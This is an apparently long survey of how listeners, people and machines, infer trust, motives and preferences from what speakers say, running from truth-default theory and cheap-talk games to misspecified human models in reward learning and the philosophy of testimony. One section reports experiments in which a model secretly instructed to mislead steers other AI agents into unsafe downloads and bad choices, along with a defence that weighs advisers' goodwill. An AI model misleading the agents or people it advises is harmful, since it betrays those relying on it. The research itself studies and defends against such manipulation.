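Levine's truth-default theory (2014) holds that people normally believe what they hear without considering whether it might be false. They start to doubt only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, an implausible detail or a warning from someone else. On this view, the habit serves them well because most statements are honest.

Experiments on lie detection fit the theory. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review found that people judged about 54% of statements correctly, recognising 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. About half of the statements in such experiments are usually lies. If only 2% were lies, people who recognised truths and lies at the same rates would be right 61% of the time, and someone who believed everything would be right 98% of the time.

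Critics accept that people lean towards belief but dispute the reason. Street argued in 2015 that listeners who can tell nothing from the speaker herself make an informed guess based on what they know about people in her situation, so they should lean towards disbelief where they expect lies. Sperber and colleagues had argued in 2010 that listeners keep track of a speaker's competence and motives, which they called epistemic vigilance. These accounts are hard to distinguish from truth-default theory by experiment, since that theory also predicts doubt when the motive to lie is obvious. But truth-default theory suggests a machine that believes people until something makes it suspicious, while the critics' accounts suggest one that adjusts its trust by degrees with every statement.

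### Inferring the motive along with the message

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, worked out the second design. Their speaker chooses her words to bring about an action a that scores well on a mixture of two rewards:

k × R_listener(a) + (1 − k) × R_speaker(a)

The speaker cares only about the listener at k = 1 and only about herself at k = 0. The listener doesn't know k, what she stands to gain, or how good the action would be for him. He starts with a probability for each combination of the three and uses Bayes' rule to update them together.

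Suppose Ruth's assistant thinks she is equally likely to prefer lemon or carrot cake, and it asks a baker who knows her which she would like more. A helpful baker names the right cake 90% of the time. A self-interested baker, who earns more on carrot cake, recommends carrot 90% of the time, whatever Ruth prefers. The assistant thinks there is a 60% chance this baker is helpful. In the last column, the assistant has also seen Ruth smile as she tasted a lemon cake, which is four times as likely if she prefers lemon.

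| Baker and Ruth's preference | Before he speaks | He says "carrot" | He says "lemon" | He says "carrot", she smiles at lemon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, she prefers carrot | 30% | 41% | 9% | 21% |
| Helpful, she prefers lemon | 30% | 5% | 79% | 9% |
| Self-interested, she prefers carrot | 20% | 27% | 6% | 14% |
| Self-interested, she prefers lemon | 20% | 27% | 6% | 56% |

An assistant that assumed the baker was helpful would be 90% sure of whichever cake he named. This one is 68% sure of carrot if he says "carrot" and 85% sure of lemon if he says "lemon", because recommending lemon costs him money. After Ruth smiles, it becomes 65% sure that she prefers lemon and 70% sure that the baker is self-interested. The trusting assistant would still be 69% sure that she prefers carrot.

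The baker's other recommendations are also evidence about his motives. If he has recommended carrot cake to five customers in a row, including Ruth, and their tastes are unrelated, the assistant should be 93% sure that he is self-interested. His advice then raises the chance that Ruth prefers carrot from 50% to only 53%.

Oktar and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. They asked 77 adults to imagine that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommended a credit card and would receive a referral bonus of $0 to $1,000. People drew stronger conclusions from recommenders they considered less selfish, and trusted recommendations less when the recommender stood to gain. Some ratings for a stranger's recommendation fell below neutral, so people seem to have suspected that the card was bad for them.

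Because k can't fall below zero, the model excludes a speaker who wants the listener to do badly. If the listener thought a speaker was equally likely to want him to do well or badly, and knew nothing else about her, he could learn nothing from her advice, just as the learner could learn nothing from Ruth's reports when it had no view on whether she was usually right.

### Messages that lose detail

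A speaker whose interests differ from the listener's may still have reason to share some information. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Crawford and Sobel worked out how much. In their standard example, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the listener must choose an action to match it. The speaker would prefer an action higher than the number by a fixed amount b, and the listener knows this.

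Suppose Ruth knows how many slices of cake her department will eat. The assistant wants to order exactly that many, but Ruth wants ten more to take home. If the assistant believed the exact number she gave, she would add ten to the true one. If it subtracted ten to correct for this, she would add twenty, so it can't trust any exact number she gives.

A vague message can be credible even when the speaker has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose Ruth wants 10 more slices than her department will eat, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100. She says either "few", meaning fewer than 30, or "many", and the assistant orders the middle of that range, 15 or 65. If her department will eat 20, she wants 30, so she does best to say "few" honestly, because an order of 15 misses by 15 slices and an order of 65 misses by 35. The line between the messages falls at 30 because she then wants 40, which is equally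 far from both orders. With a third message, she would sometimes gain by choosing a false one.

In general, N messages can be credible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 100, where b is measured in slices. Each range must be 4b wider than the one below it.

| Extra slices Ruth wants | Most messages that can carry information |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 (up to 13, 13 to 47, over 47) |
| 10 | 2 (up to 30, over 30) |
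| 25 or more | 1, which tells the assistant nothing |

These are upper limits. If the assistant ignored everything Ruth said, she would have no reason to choose her words carefully, so it is always possible that they communicate nothing. The calculation also assumes that she loses nothing by lying. Cai and Wang (2006) found that in laboratory versions of the game, speakers revealed more, and listeners relied on them more, than the theory predicts. *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict* (Franke, de Jager and van Rooij, 2009) suggests that one reason people are honest outside the laboratory is that they gain status by giving good information and lose it when others catch them out. Ruth has a reputation to protect if the assistant can check what she says by counting the leftover slices every week.

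The result applies to what people say they want whenever a machine serves more than one person. Ruth has little reason to exaggerate to an assistant that works only for her, but if an assistant divides a budget or a calendar among colleagues, each of them has a reason to overstate how much they care. The assistant can then learn roughly who cares a lot and who cares a little, but not exactly how much each person cares.

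### Misleading without lying

A speaker can mislead without lying, and true statements most easily mislead a listener who infers more than the words literally say. Suppose Ruth ate all three cookies and wants to hide it. If she says "I ate some of the cookies", a literal listener gives a one in three chance that she ate them all, while the pragmatic listener at β = 1 gives one in nine. If the pragmatic listener thinks there is an even chance that she would say "some" whether or not she ate them all, he gives 24%.

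Grice explained inferences about what a speaker implies by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, which leaves it unclear why people draw them from speakers they distrust. *Strategic conversation* (Asher and Lascarides, 2013) discusses the trial of a man named Bronston. A prosecutor asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he answered that his company had had one for about six months. That was true, but he had also had a personal account. The prosecutor knew this, so he couldn't have thought Bronston was trying to help him, but he still took the answer as a "no". Bronston was convicted of perjury, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the prosecutor should have pressed for a direct answer.

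Asher and Lascarides conclude that people interpret a reply by how it fits the conversation, whether or not they think the speaker shares their aims. They separate the safety of an inference (whether the speaker could plausibly deny having meant it) from its credibility (whether to believe it). If Bronston had said that only his company had an account, he could not have denied implying "no", though the implication would have been just as false. A learner can likewise work out what Ruth's words convey, then how firmly she has committed herself to it, and finally whether to believe it.

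People use this kind of deception when it benefits them. Franke, Dulcinati and Pouscoulous (2020) had players describe situations to a partner or to an opponent. They report outright lies, descriptions too vague to help, and true descriptions that say less than the speaker knows. Outside such games, selected facts may mislead people as effectively as lies. *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment that supports the conclusion in its title. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a company-funded researcher who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. A learner that checked only whether each statement was true would miss this deception.

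A listener who knows that the speaker is choosing her evidence can learn from how weak it is. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) describes the Stick Contest, in which a judge must decide whether five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, average more than five inches. A contestant who can see all five sticks wants the judge to say yes, and is allowed to show him one of them.

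Suppose each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from one to nine, and she shows one of six inches. If the judge thinks she picked it at random, his estimate of the chance that the average is above five inches rises from 47% to 54%. If he thinks she showed her longest stick, he concludes that the other four are no longer than six inches, and his estimate falls to 3%. In that case, an eight-inch stick would leave his estimate about where it started, and only a nine-inch stick would raise it.

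Barnett and colleagues tested this on 723 people, with some contestants arguing for "longer" and others for "shorter". They first asked each person which stick a contestant would show. The 67% who expected the strongest available stick moved away from the contestant's side when they saw weak evidence, to an average of 34.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. The others showed no reliable effect. People's estimates moved much less than they should according to the calculation. *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026) describes another experiment, in which people guessed the size and position of a rectangle from the clues of helpful, random or misleading informants. It reports limits in how well people reason about the random and misleading ones.

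### Language models and biased advice

If a learner uses a language model to judge speakers' motives, its conclusions depend on how much the model discounts claims from speakers who stand to gain. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave models short scenes like the credit card one and asked how trustworthy the speaker was, how much she stood to gain, and how good the product was. They then used Oktar and colleagues' formula to estimate the product's quality from the first two answers. For four large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this estimate correlated with the third answer at 0.79 to 0.91.

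With transcripts of 300 real YouTube sponsorships, the correlations for all three models tested fell below 0.2. Reminding the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the highest correlation to 0.31. The models did better on short transcripts, so the sales talk may have distracted them. A low correlation shows that a model's judgements of the speaker hardly affected its judgement of the product, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the advertisement misled the model.

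More recent models fail in a similar way when they act on advice. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on finding a safe download, choosing a good deal among online listings and picking a secure code change. Another model, GPT-5, advised them under secret instructions either to help or to mislead. Without advice, the models solved about 71% of the tasks. Good advice raised this to 91%, and bad advice lowered it to about 31%.

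When prompted to rate the advisers' suggestions from −1 to 1, the models gave the misleading adviser's suggestions an average of −0.47 and the helpful adviser's 0.54. Robinson and colleagues therefore built a system that collects this rating separately, without showing the rater the adviser's arguments, and uses it to update an estimate of the adviser's goodwill. The agent follows the adviser only when that estimate exceeds an estimate of the agent's own ability.

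This raised the success rate under bad advice by 36 points, but lowered it under good advice by 17, to about 74%. The system therefore kept only about 3 of the 20 points that good advice had added. It mostly protects the agent by getting it to ignore advisers, because under the formula, if trust starts at 0.5 and the agent rates its own ability at 0.7, a first suggestion can outweigh the agent's own choice only if the agent rates the suggestion above 0.89. There were only 24 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

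Models seem to do better when the pressure is explicit. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) gave models audit decisions and had a superior or a client's finance chief push for a particular estimate. The paper reports that adding an inducement, such as a hint about employment, never made the models yield more, and that the commercial models usually called the employment hint a threat. The inducements also praised the model, which makes it harder to tell what caused the resistance.

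Models may also start out too charitable. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found that models attributed kinder motives to a whistleblower than people did. The signal for self-interest and intent to harm was as weak in the models' internal states as in their answers, which suggests that they were not hiding malice they had noticed. In the baker example, such a model would start with too high a probability that he is helpful, and this error would affect every later figure.

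### Who labels the lies

Armstrong objects in *Normative assumptions* that training a machine on statements people have marked as true or false only moves the question of trust to the people doing the marking. If we doubt someone who says "I am not racist", it doesn't help if she adds that she was telling the truth. If other people mark the statements, someone would have to check those people too.

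A sincerity label adds information only if the labeller knows something that the machine can't get from the statement. Suppose the machine assigns an 80% probability that Ruth's stated preference is sincere, and an observer with the average skill in Bond and DePaulo's review then judges her truthful. Such observers judge 61% of truths and 53% of lies to be truthful, so the label raises the probability only to about 82%. Ten observers who watch the same face add little more information than one, since whatever misleads the first will probably mislead the others.

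Evidence other than testimony can end the regress for motives and for facts that leave traces. The bakery's price list shows that the baker earns more on carrot cake, and the leftovers show how many slices the department ate. Such evidence can also help with wants if it bears on them independently of what Ruth says, as her smile at the lemon cake does. Comparing several such sources can show how often each one errs, as it did earlier with her actions, words and expressions, but only if we assume that at least one of them is right more often than not. Independent evidence therefore replaces an endless series of labellers with one assumption, which has to come from outside that evidence.

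Armstrong says that some ways of collecting human judgements work better than others, and experiments on lying are a good example. Researchers often don't need anyone to label the lies, because they tell some people to lie and others to be honest. When the subject is a feeling, though, they may ask someone to describe a person she likes as if she disliked him, and they have only her word that she likes him.

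## The cost of a wrong speaker model

People who lie, joke or forget mislead an assistant because its speaker model doesn't describe them. No model will describe everyone, so a designer also needs to know which wrong model does the least harm. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a machine that assumes the person it is watching is going about her business with one that assumes she is trying to teach it what she wants.

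They call the first kind of person literal and the second pedagogic. The literal person pursues her goal without thinking about what an observer will learn from it, and she may not speak at all. She has little to do with the literal listener, who takes words at their conventional meaning. The pedagogic person chooses her actions partly for what they reveal, much as the rational speech act speaker chooses her words.

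### A ranking of mismatches

The person and the machine play a game in which both receive the same payoff, such as the accuracy of the machine's guess about her reward function. Let U(H, R) be the payoff when the person behaves in way H and the machine responds in way R.

- H₀ is a person who simply pursues her goal.
- R₀ is the machine's best response to H₀, so it assumes no teaching.
- H₁ is a person who teaches, and who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
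- R₁ is the machine's best response to H₁, so it assumes teaching.

Milli and Dragan prove that, whatever the task,

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ improves on H₀ when the machine is R₀.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

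A machine that overlooks someone's teaching does no worse than a machine that assumes teaching where there is none. The proof's premises are that the machine responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes, and that a person who teaches does at least as well with R₀, the machine that doesn't assume teaching, as a person who doesn't teach. The person can be irrational in any other way, but the second premise fails if her attempts to teach only confuse the machine.

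Milli and Dragan use a lawn to illustrate the two kinds of person. A robot watches Ruth walk to her gate and has to work out whether she minds it crossing the grass. If she minds, she takes the path. If she doesn't mind and only wants to reach the gate, she is equally likely to take either route. If she doesn't mind and is teaching the robot, she walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

Suppose the robot has an errand on the far side of the lawn and initially assigns equal probability to Ruth minding if it crosses and not minding. Crossing is worth 4 if she doesn't mind and −4 if she does. Going round is worth 0, and asking her first reduces the payoff by 1. If Ruth takes the path, R₀ assigns probability 1/3 to her not minding, so it asks. R₁ assigns probability 0, so it goes round. If she walks on the grass, both robots cross.

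| | Ruth teaches | Ruth just walks to the gate |
|---|---|---|
| R₁, which assumes teaching | 2 | 1 |
| R₀, which assumes no teaching | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The payoffs follow the ranking, but they don't make R₀ the safer robot. Wrongly assuming that Ruth teaches lowers the payoff by 0.25 compared with the right assumption, while wrongly assuming that she doesn't lowers it by 0.5. R₀ scores 1.5 with a teaching Ruth, mainly because her teaching helps either robot. A designer can choose the robot but not the person, so the better choice depends on how many people teach. In this example, R₁ does better on average if more than a third of them do.

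### Sixty people on a grid

Milli and Dragan tested the two assumptions on data that Ho, Littman and colleagues had published in 2016. Sixty people, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, moved across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, each either safe or taking away 2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for their own points. People in the other group knew that a learner would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would earn the learner's points too. This second group was more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles. The loops earned no points, but they showed the learner that those colours were safe.

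Two simulated robots then guessed from the routes which of the eight reward functions was the true one. One assumed that people were noisily maximising their points. The other assumed that people also cared about how much each step would raise the first robot's confidence in the true reward function.

The robot that assumed people were teaching did better with simulated people who followed the teaching model exactly, but not with real people. The robot that assumed no teaching did at least as well with real people, whether or not they were trying to teach. Its lead among those who were trying to teach could be due to chance, so the result is better evidence that assuming teaching didn't help than that it did harm.

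This is partly because people who are trying to teach don't all behave as the model expects. The model without teaching was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who played only for themselves, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. These percentages are rough, since there were only sixty people in the two groups, and some of the other 30% of those asked to teach may have been teaching in a way the model doesn't describe. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70% taught, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell by about ten points to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed.

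That fall isn't large enough to explain the result. Milli and Dragan note that at 90% the robot that assumed people were teaching would still have been ahead, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified. A model in which people teach on some steps and not on others fitted the routes far better than either pure model, but a robot that used it guessed no more accurately.

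Findings from routes across a grid may not carry over to language, because people may be better at teaching with words. The mushroom guides' remarks only partly support the warning about wrong speaker models, since reasoning about why a guide had spoken helped with instructions but not with descriptions.

### Better predictions and worse inferences

A better model of people does not always help a robot, because predicting what people do differs from inferring what they want. Milli and Dragan show this with nine observations, which we can treat as remarks from nine people whose favourite cake we already know.

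| Favourite | Said "lemon" | Said "either" | Said "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon (3 people) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chocolate (6 people) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A predicts exactly these frequencies, with people saying "either" a third of the time and otherwise naming their favourite. Under Model B, lemon lovers do the same, but chocolate lovers say "either" two thirds of the time. Model A predicts the nine remarks better, giving them a probability of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, which is four times Model B's (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵.

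Now suppose a learner hears the remarks and has to infer the favourites, starting from even odds. Both models get "lemon" and "chocolate" right with certainty, so only the three people who said "either" matter. Model A gives each of them a 1/2 chance of preferring either cake, so the probability it gives to the three true favourites is 1/8, or 12.5%. Model B gives 1/3 to lemon and 2/3 to chocolate, and as one of the three prefers lemon and two prefer chocolate, its figure is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, or 14.8%. (The paper prints 8/81 for Model B, which would reverse the result, but its data give 4/27.)

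Model B does better because two errors cancel. The learner started from even odds although twice as many people preferred chocolate, and Model B happens to make up for this by overestimating how often chocolate lovers say "either". If the learner had started from the right proportions, Model A would have reached 14.8% and Model B only 12.8%. So correcting one part of a learner can make it worse while another part is still wrong.

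Better prediction can also fail to help a learner infer people's values, because much of what people say has nothing to do with what they want. A speaker model improves its predictions by learning people's spelling and favourite phrases, but the learner needs it to capture accurately how the probability of a remark depends on what the speaker wants. This matters particularly for language models, which are trained to predict text.

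More accurate models of people often lead to better inferences. For *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then gave a learner a series of models running from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the learner inferred where the pad was. But the learner had only one number to infer, and each model in the series moved directly towards how the players behaved, so the test doesn't cover a model that improves in one respect and stays wrong in another.

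### When teacher and learner match

*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) reports large gains from teaching. In its simulation, one robot arm shows another how to put three blocks into one of 35 arrangements. A demonstration can be ambiguous, since moving the blue block next to the green one may also bring it next to the red one. Some teachers had extra training that rewarded them for recognising their own goal from their own movements, which cut the share of ambiguous demonstrations in a set of difficult cases from 64% to 9%. Some learners had the same training. The score is how often the learner recognises the teacher's goal multiplied by how often it can reach a goal itself.

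| Who had the extra training | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Learner only | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Teacher only | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The gain from 0.15 to 0.62 shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, because a learner with many examples can resolve ambiguity without help.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' trained learner scores 0.52 with an ordinary teacher, well above the 0.15 of the untrained pair. In Milli and Dragan's ranking, an ordinary teacher with a learner that expects teaching comes last, but that ranking doesn't apply here because this learner has no model of the teacher and so can't wrongly assume that someone is teaching. It infers the goal by finding which one would have led it to make the same movements, and its training makes its own movements for different goals easier to tell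 apart.

The teacher was also a machine that told the learner whether each guess was right. Ruth's assistant seldom gets such reliable feedback. Both studies found that, in simulations, a teacher does best with a learner that suits it, but only Milli and Dragan tested people.

### Errors that repeat

A learner can't always correct for a wrong speaker model by collecting more reports, because reports that repeat the same error give no more evidence than a single report. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Ruth has mixed up the names of two cakes. If she has, everything she says about them is wrong, and otherwise everything she says is right. However often she says that she prefers the lemon one, the odds stay at 9 to 1 that she does.

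The learner reaches a very different estimate if it treats each report as a separate chance to be wrong. The last column of the table allows for both a 10% chance that she has the names mixed up and a further 10% chance of a slip each time she speaks.

| Reports that agree | Errors independent | Error shared by all reports | Both kinds of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 |
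| 3 | 729 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 8.9 to 1 |
| 5 | 59,049 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 9.0 to 1 |

Repetition removes the slips, but it can't take the odds past 9 to 1.

Suppose Ruth has asked an assistant five times for a lemon wedding cake, which costs £500 and can't be returned. There is a one in ten chance that she has mixed up the names of the flavours, in which case all five requests are wrong. Ordering now would therefore lose £50 on average, so a £10 tasting is worth paying for. An assistant that treats the five requests as independent expects to lose less than a penny, so it orders the cake without a tasting.

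Evidence that could be wrong for a different reason, such as a smile when she tastes the lemon cake, can raise the odds further. Asking ten relatives adds nothing if they all heard about the cake from Ruth.

The same limit appears in more general results. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that can't fully observe the situations it asks about and estimates them with an imperfect model. The paper proves a bound on the error in the inferred reward. One part of the bound falls as people make more comparisons. Another part is proportional to the error in the learner's estimates, so more comparisons can't remove it while those estimates stay wrong.

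### How far a small error can lead

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a slightly wrong model can lead to a disastrously wrong reward function. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank every course of action identically, to 1, when they are opposites. If a model's predictions change smoothly with the reward, as they do under noisy rationality, an arbitrarily small departure from the model can put the inferred reward at a distance of almost 1 from the true one.

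The clearest case is someone who hardly cares which option she gets. Suppose Ruth barely prefers lemon to chocolate and would choose it 50.2% of the time, but a slight habit of reaching to the left lowers this to 49.7%. A learner that doesn't know about the habit infers that she prefers chocolate. This is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale, because the scale ignores how strongly she feels, but the mistake makes almost no difference to Ruth.

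Their results on other mistakes are more worrying. A learner that is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts later rewards, or about how actions affect the world, can infer a reward function about 0.5 away from the true one, roughly the distance between two unrelated reward functions. The cause is the "potential" that behaviour leaves undetermined. A potential that cancels out at one discount rate doesn't fully cancel at another, and since it can be as large as we like, what remains can outweigh the real reward. By contrast, a wrong value of β with the right sign only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same for a person who is more or less random than the learner assumes.

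Hong and colleagues come to a more hopeful conclusion. They also construct cases in which a tiny error in the model causes a huge one in the reward, but only by altering the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the learner has seen. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

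where c is a positive number that measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the divergence halves this ceiling, although the error beneath it needn't fall at every step, so the nine remarks don't contradict the theorem.

The two papers differ because they start from different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data point to a single reward function, which excludes the undetermined potential. They also measure error by the numerical distance between the two reward functions, so reversing two nearly equal preferences counts as a small error. Skalse and Abate object to both choices and point out that nobody has shown how often log-concavity holds.

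The condition sometimes fails for speech. It implies that as Ruth's opinion of something rises, the probability that she makes any given remark about it can't fall and then rise. Irony violates this, because an ironic speaker may call a meeting "great" if it was awful or great, but not if it was tolerable. A learner listening to ironic speakers therefore can't rely on the theorem.

Other results concern mistakes about what a remark or a choice refers to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a learner that hears people compare situations and assumes they are describing only the reward of each situation, when they are also counting what it leads to. For example, Ruth may say she would rather have a cinema ticket than not, because she wants to see the film. In the paper's example, a step with a reward of -1 leads to a large gain. The learner comes to value the step for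 its own sake and, if the gain is large enough, repeats it forever, losing 1 each time.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when a learner is wrong about which options a person had. Suppose Ruth likes lemon cake best, but the café has run out, so she orders carrot. An assistant that thinks lemon was available concludes that she prefers carrot. In the worst case, the person's choice is, by her true reward, the worst of the options the learner thinks she had, and the learner moves strongly towards the opposite reward. Speaker models run the same risk, because their conclusions depend on a list of things the speaker could have said.

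### Comparing the remedies

One remedy is to broaden the speaker model to cover more of human behavior. Skalse and Abate review attempts to add impatience and attitudes to risk, and to learn people's biases from data, which Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 and found difficult. Broadening the model can be worth the effort. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed learning far more than switching between kinds of irrationality that the learner knew about. But a broader model also allows more explanations for each remark, so the learner needs more evidence.

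*Mind the Gap* (2026) proves guarantees for learning from comparisons even when the logistic model of choice is wrong. The guarantees include an extra term for the part of people's choices that the model can't fit. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no single reward function can fit these preferences, however much data the learner has.

A learner can instead infer what kind of speaker it has, as the mushroom listener did when it inferred the guide's horizon. This requires evidence that distinguishes the kinds. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that choices between two options aren't enough to identify hidden types among people with different preferences, and that a learner needs rankings of three or more options.

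 *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* treats this as a reason to model the mixture of people explicitly.

Feedback makes the task easier. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had language models build structures from blocks, following instructions from two simulated speakers. Both speakers sometimes left out a colour or a number. One speaker's missing details always matched the structure the model had just built. The other's matched in only 4 of 12 cases, although what she did say was reliable. After each attempt, the model saw the structure the speaker had in mind. It gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and could give up 5 to ask a question.

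Asking earns 5 points if the answer resolves the instruction, so guessing is better only when the chance of being right is above 75%. A builder should therefore guess with the reliable speaker, which earns 120 points over 12 incomplete instructions. With the unreliable speaker it should ask, which earns 60 points, while guessing loses 40. A single mismatch is enough to show which speaker is unreliable. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 rated themselves less confident with the unreliable speaker, but they didn't use that difference when deciding whether to ask. Some asked both speakers too often, and others guessed when they should have asked. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

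Human listeners often deal with an unreliable speaker by reading less into her words. When someone says "pick up the tall cup", listeners look at the tall cup sooner if there is also a short cup, because "tall" suggests a contrast. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes experiments in which this effect disappeared after a speaker had used too many words, too few, or the wrong ones. Listeners kept the literal meaning and dropped the inference. A machine could do the same, but it would miss what cooperative speakers convey indirectly, as R₀ does on the lawn when Ruth is teaching.

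Asking again is the most direct remedy, but it only works if the new question can expose the old error. If Ruth has the names mixed up, asking "Which of these two slices do you prefer?" helps, but asking "Are you sure you want lemon?" doesn't.

Milli and Dragan suggest building machines that people find easier to teach, and they think simpler machines may turn out to be better for this reason. If Ruth knows that the robot takes her walk to the gate at face value, she can learn to step onto the grass when she wants to show it that it may cross.

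## Whether default trust in people's reports is justified

A designer who expects every speaker model to be wrong somewhere still has to choose a starting point. Most models so far start from trust, either by setting β above zero or by assuming that a report is true more often than not. Philosophers have disputed since the eighteenth century whether a listener is justified in trusting by default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* asks whether testimony, meaning anything we learn from other people's word, is a basic source of justified belief or reduces to perception, memory and inference.

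### Earned trust and inborn trust

David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that we should trust witnesses only because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts. Before that experience, we can't see any connection between a report and the truth. We would have no confidence in what people tell us if we had not observed that they generally remember well, lean towards honesty and feel ashamed when caught lying. Our trust should therefore depend on how accurate reports have been, and Hume would lower it when witnesses contradict each other, have something to gain, hesitate or insist too forcefully. On his view, ε, the chance that a report is false, is a frequency that the listener has to estimate.

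Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that trust doesn't come from experience. If it did, it would grow with experience, yet it is strongest in small children, who have the least. He thought that people are born with a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what they hear. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* describes the tendency to believe as a rule, "Accept others' assertions", which people learn to override as they grow up, though different people override it in different circumstances. Reid may be right about how trust begins, but an inborn habit can mislead, so its origin doesn't show that we are right to keep it.

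C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992) challenges Hume's evidence for trusting reports, which is "our" observation that they match the facts. If Hume means each person's own observation, nobody has checked more than a tiny share of what they have been told. If he means the experience of humanity as a whole, we know about most of that only because other people have told us, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to establish.

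The difficulty is worse for reports about wants. When Ruth says there is lemon cake in the kitchen, a listener can go and look. When she says she wants it, he can only check whether her words predict what she does, and the reversed pair would pass that check too.

### Burge's argument from reason

Tyler Burge defended default trust without relying on experience at all. His paper *Content Preservation* (1993) proposes an Acceptance Principle, which entitles a person to accept what someone presents as true, provided that he understands it and has no stronger reason not to. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs the argument for it:

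1. A message that we can understand is a sign of a rational source, because only a being that forms beliefs and intentions for reasons can produce one.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because such a being has abilities that tend to give it true beliefs, and it corrects its errors.
3. So a message that we can understand is a sign of truth, unless we have grounds for doubt.

The argument does not depend on facts about human beings and, as Graham notes, would apply equally to a Martian or an intelligent blob. According to *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013), it relies on two default entitlements: to rely on our own understanding of the message and to rely on the rationality of its source. These roughly match the conditions of shared meaning and truthfulness.

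The weak point is that a rational speaker may have good reason to lie, like the baker who earns more on carrot cake. Burge accepts this but thinks reason has more than one function, including serving the speaker's interests and presenting the truth regardless of anyone's interests. A liar's reason serves her interests by failing to present the truth. Burge argues that a listener who sees no sign that special interests are involved may presume that the speaker's reason is fulfilling both functions, and therefore that she is sincere.

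Graham agrees that we may believe people by default, but doubts that the nature of reason explains why. One objection is that a thing can have a function without usually fulfilling it. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, though that is their function. A baseball player who bats above .350 is one of the best in the league, although he fails more often than he succeeds. A learner has to take this into account, because if Ruth named the cake she preferred only 35% of the time when choosing between two, the learner should infer that she prefers the one she didn't name.

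Another objection is that sincere reports are only as reliable as the beliefs behind them. Much of what people tell us comes from perception, and Burge had concluded by 2003 that perception is not guaranteed to be reliable, even in normal conditions. If so, reason alone can't guarantee that reports based on perception are reliable either. Reports about wants have the same weakness because they depend on self-knowledge, which isn't guaranteed to be reliable either.

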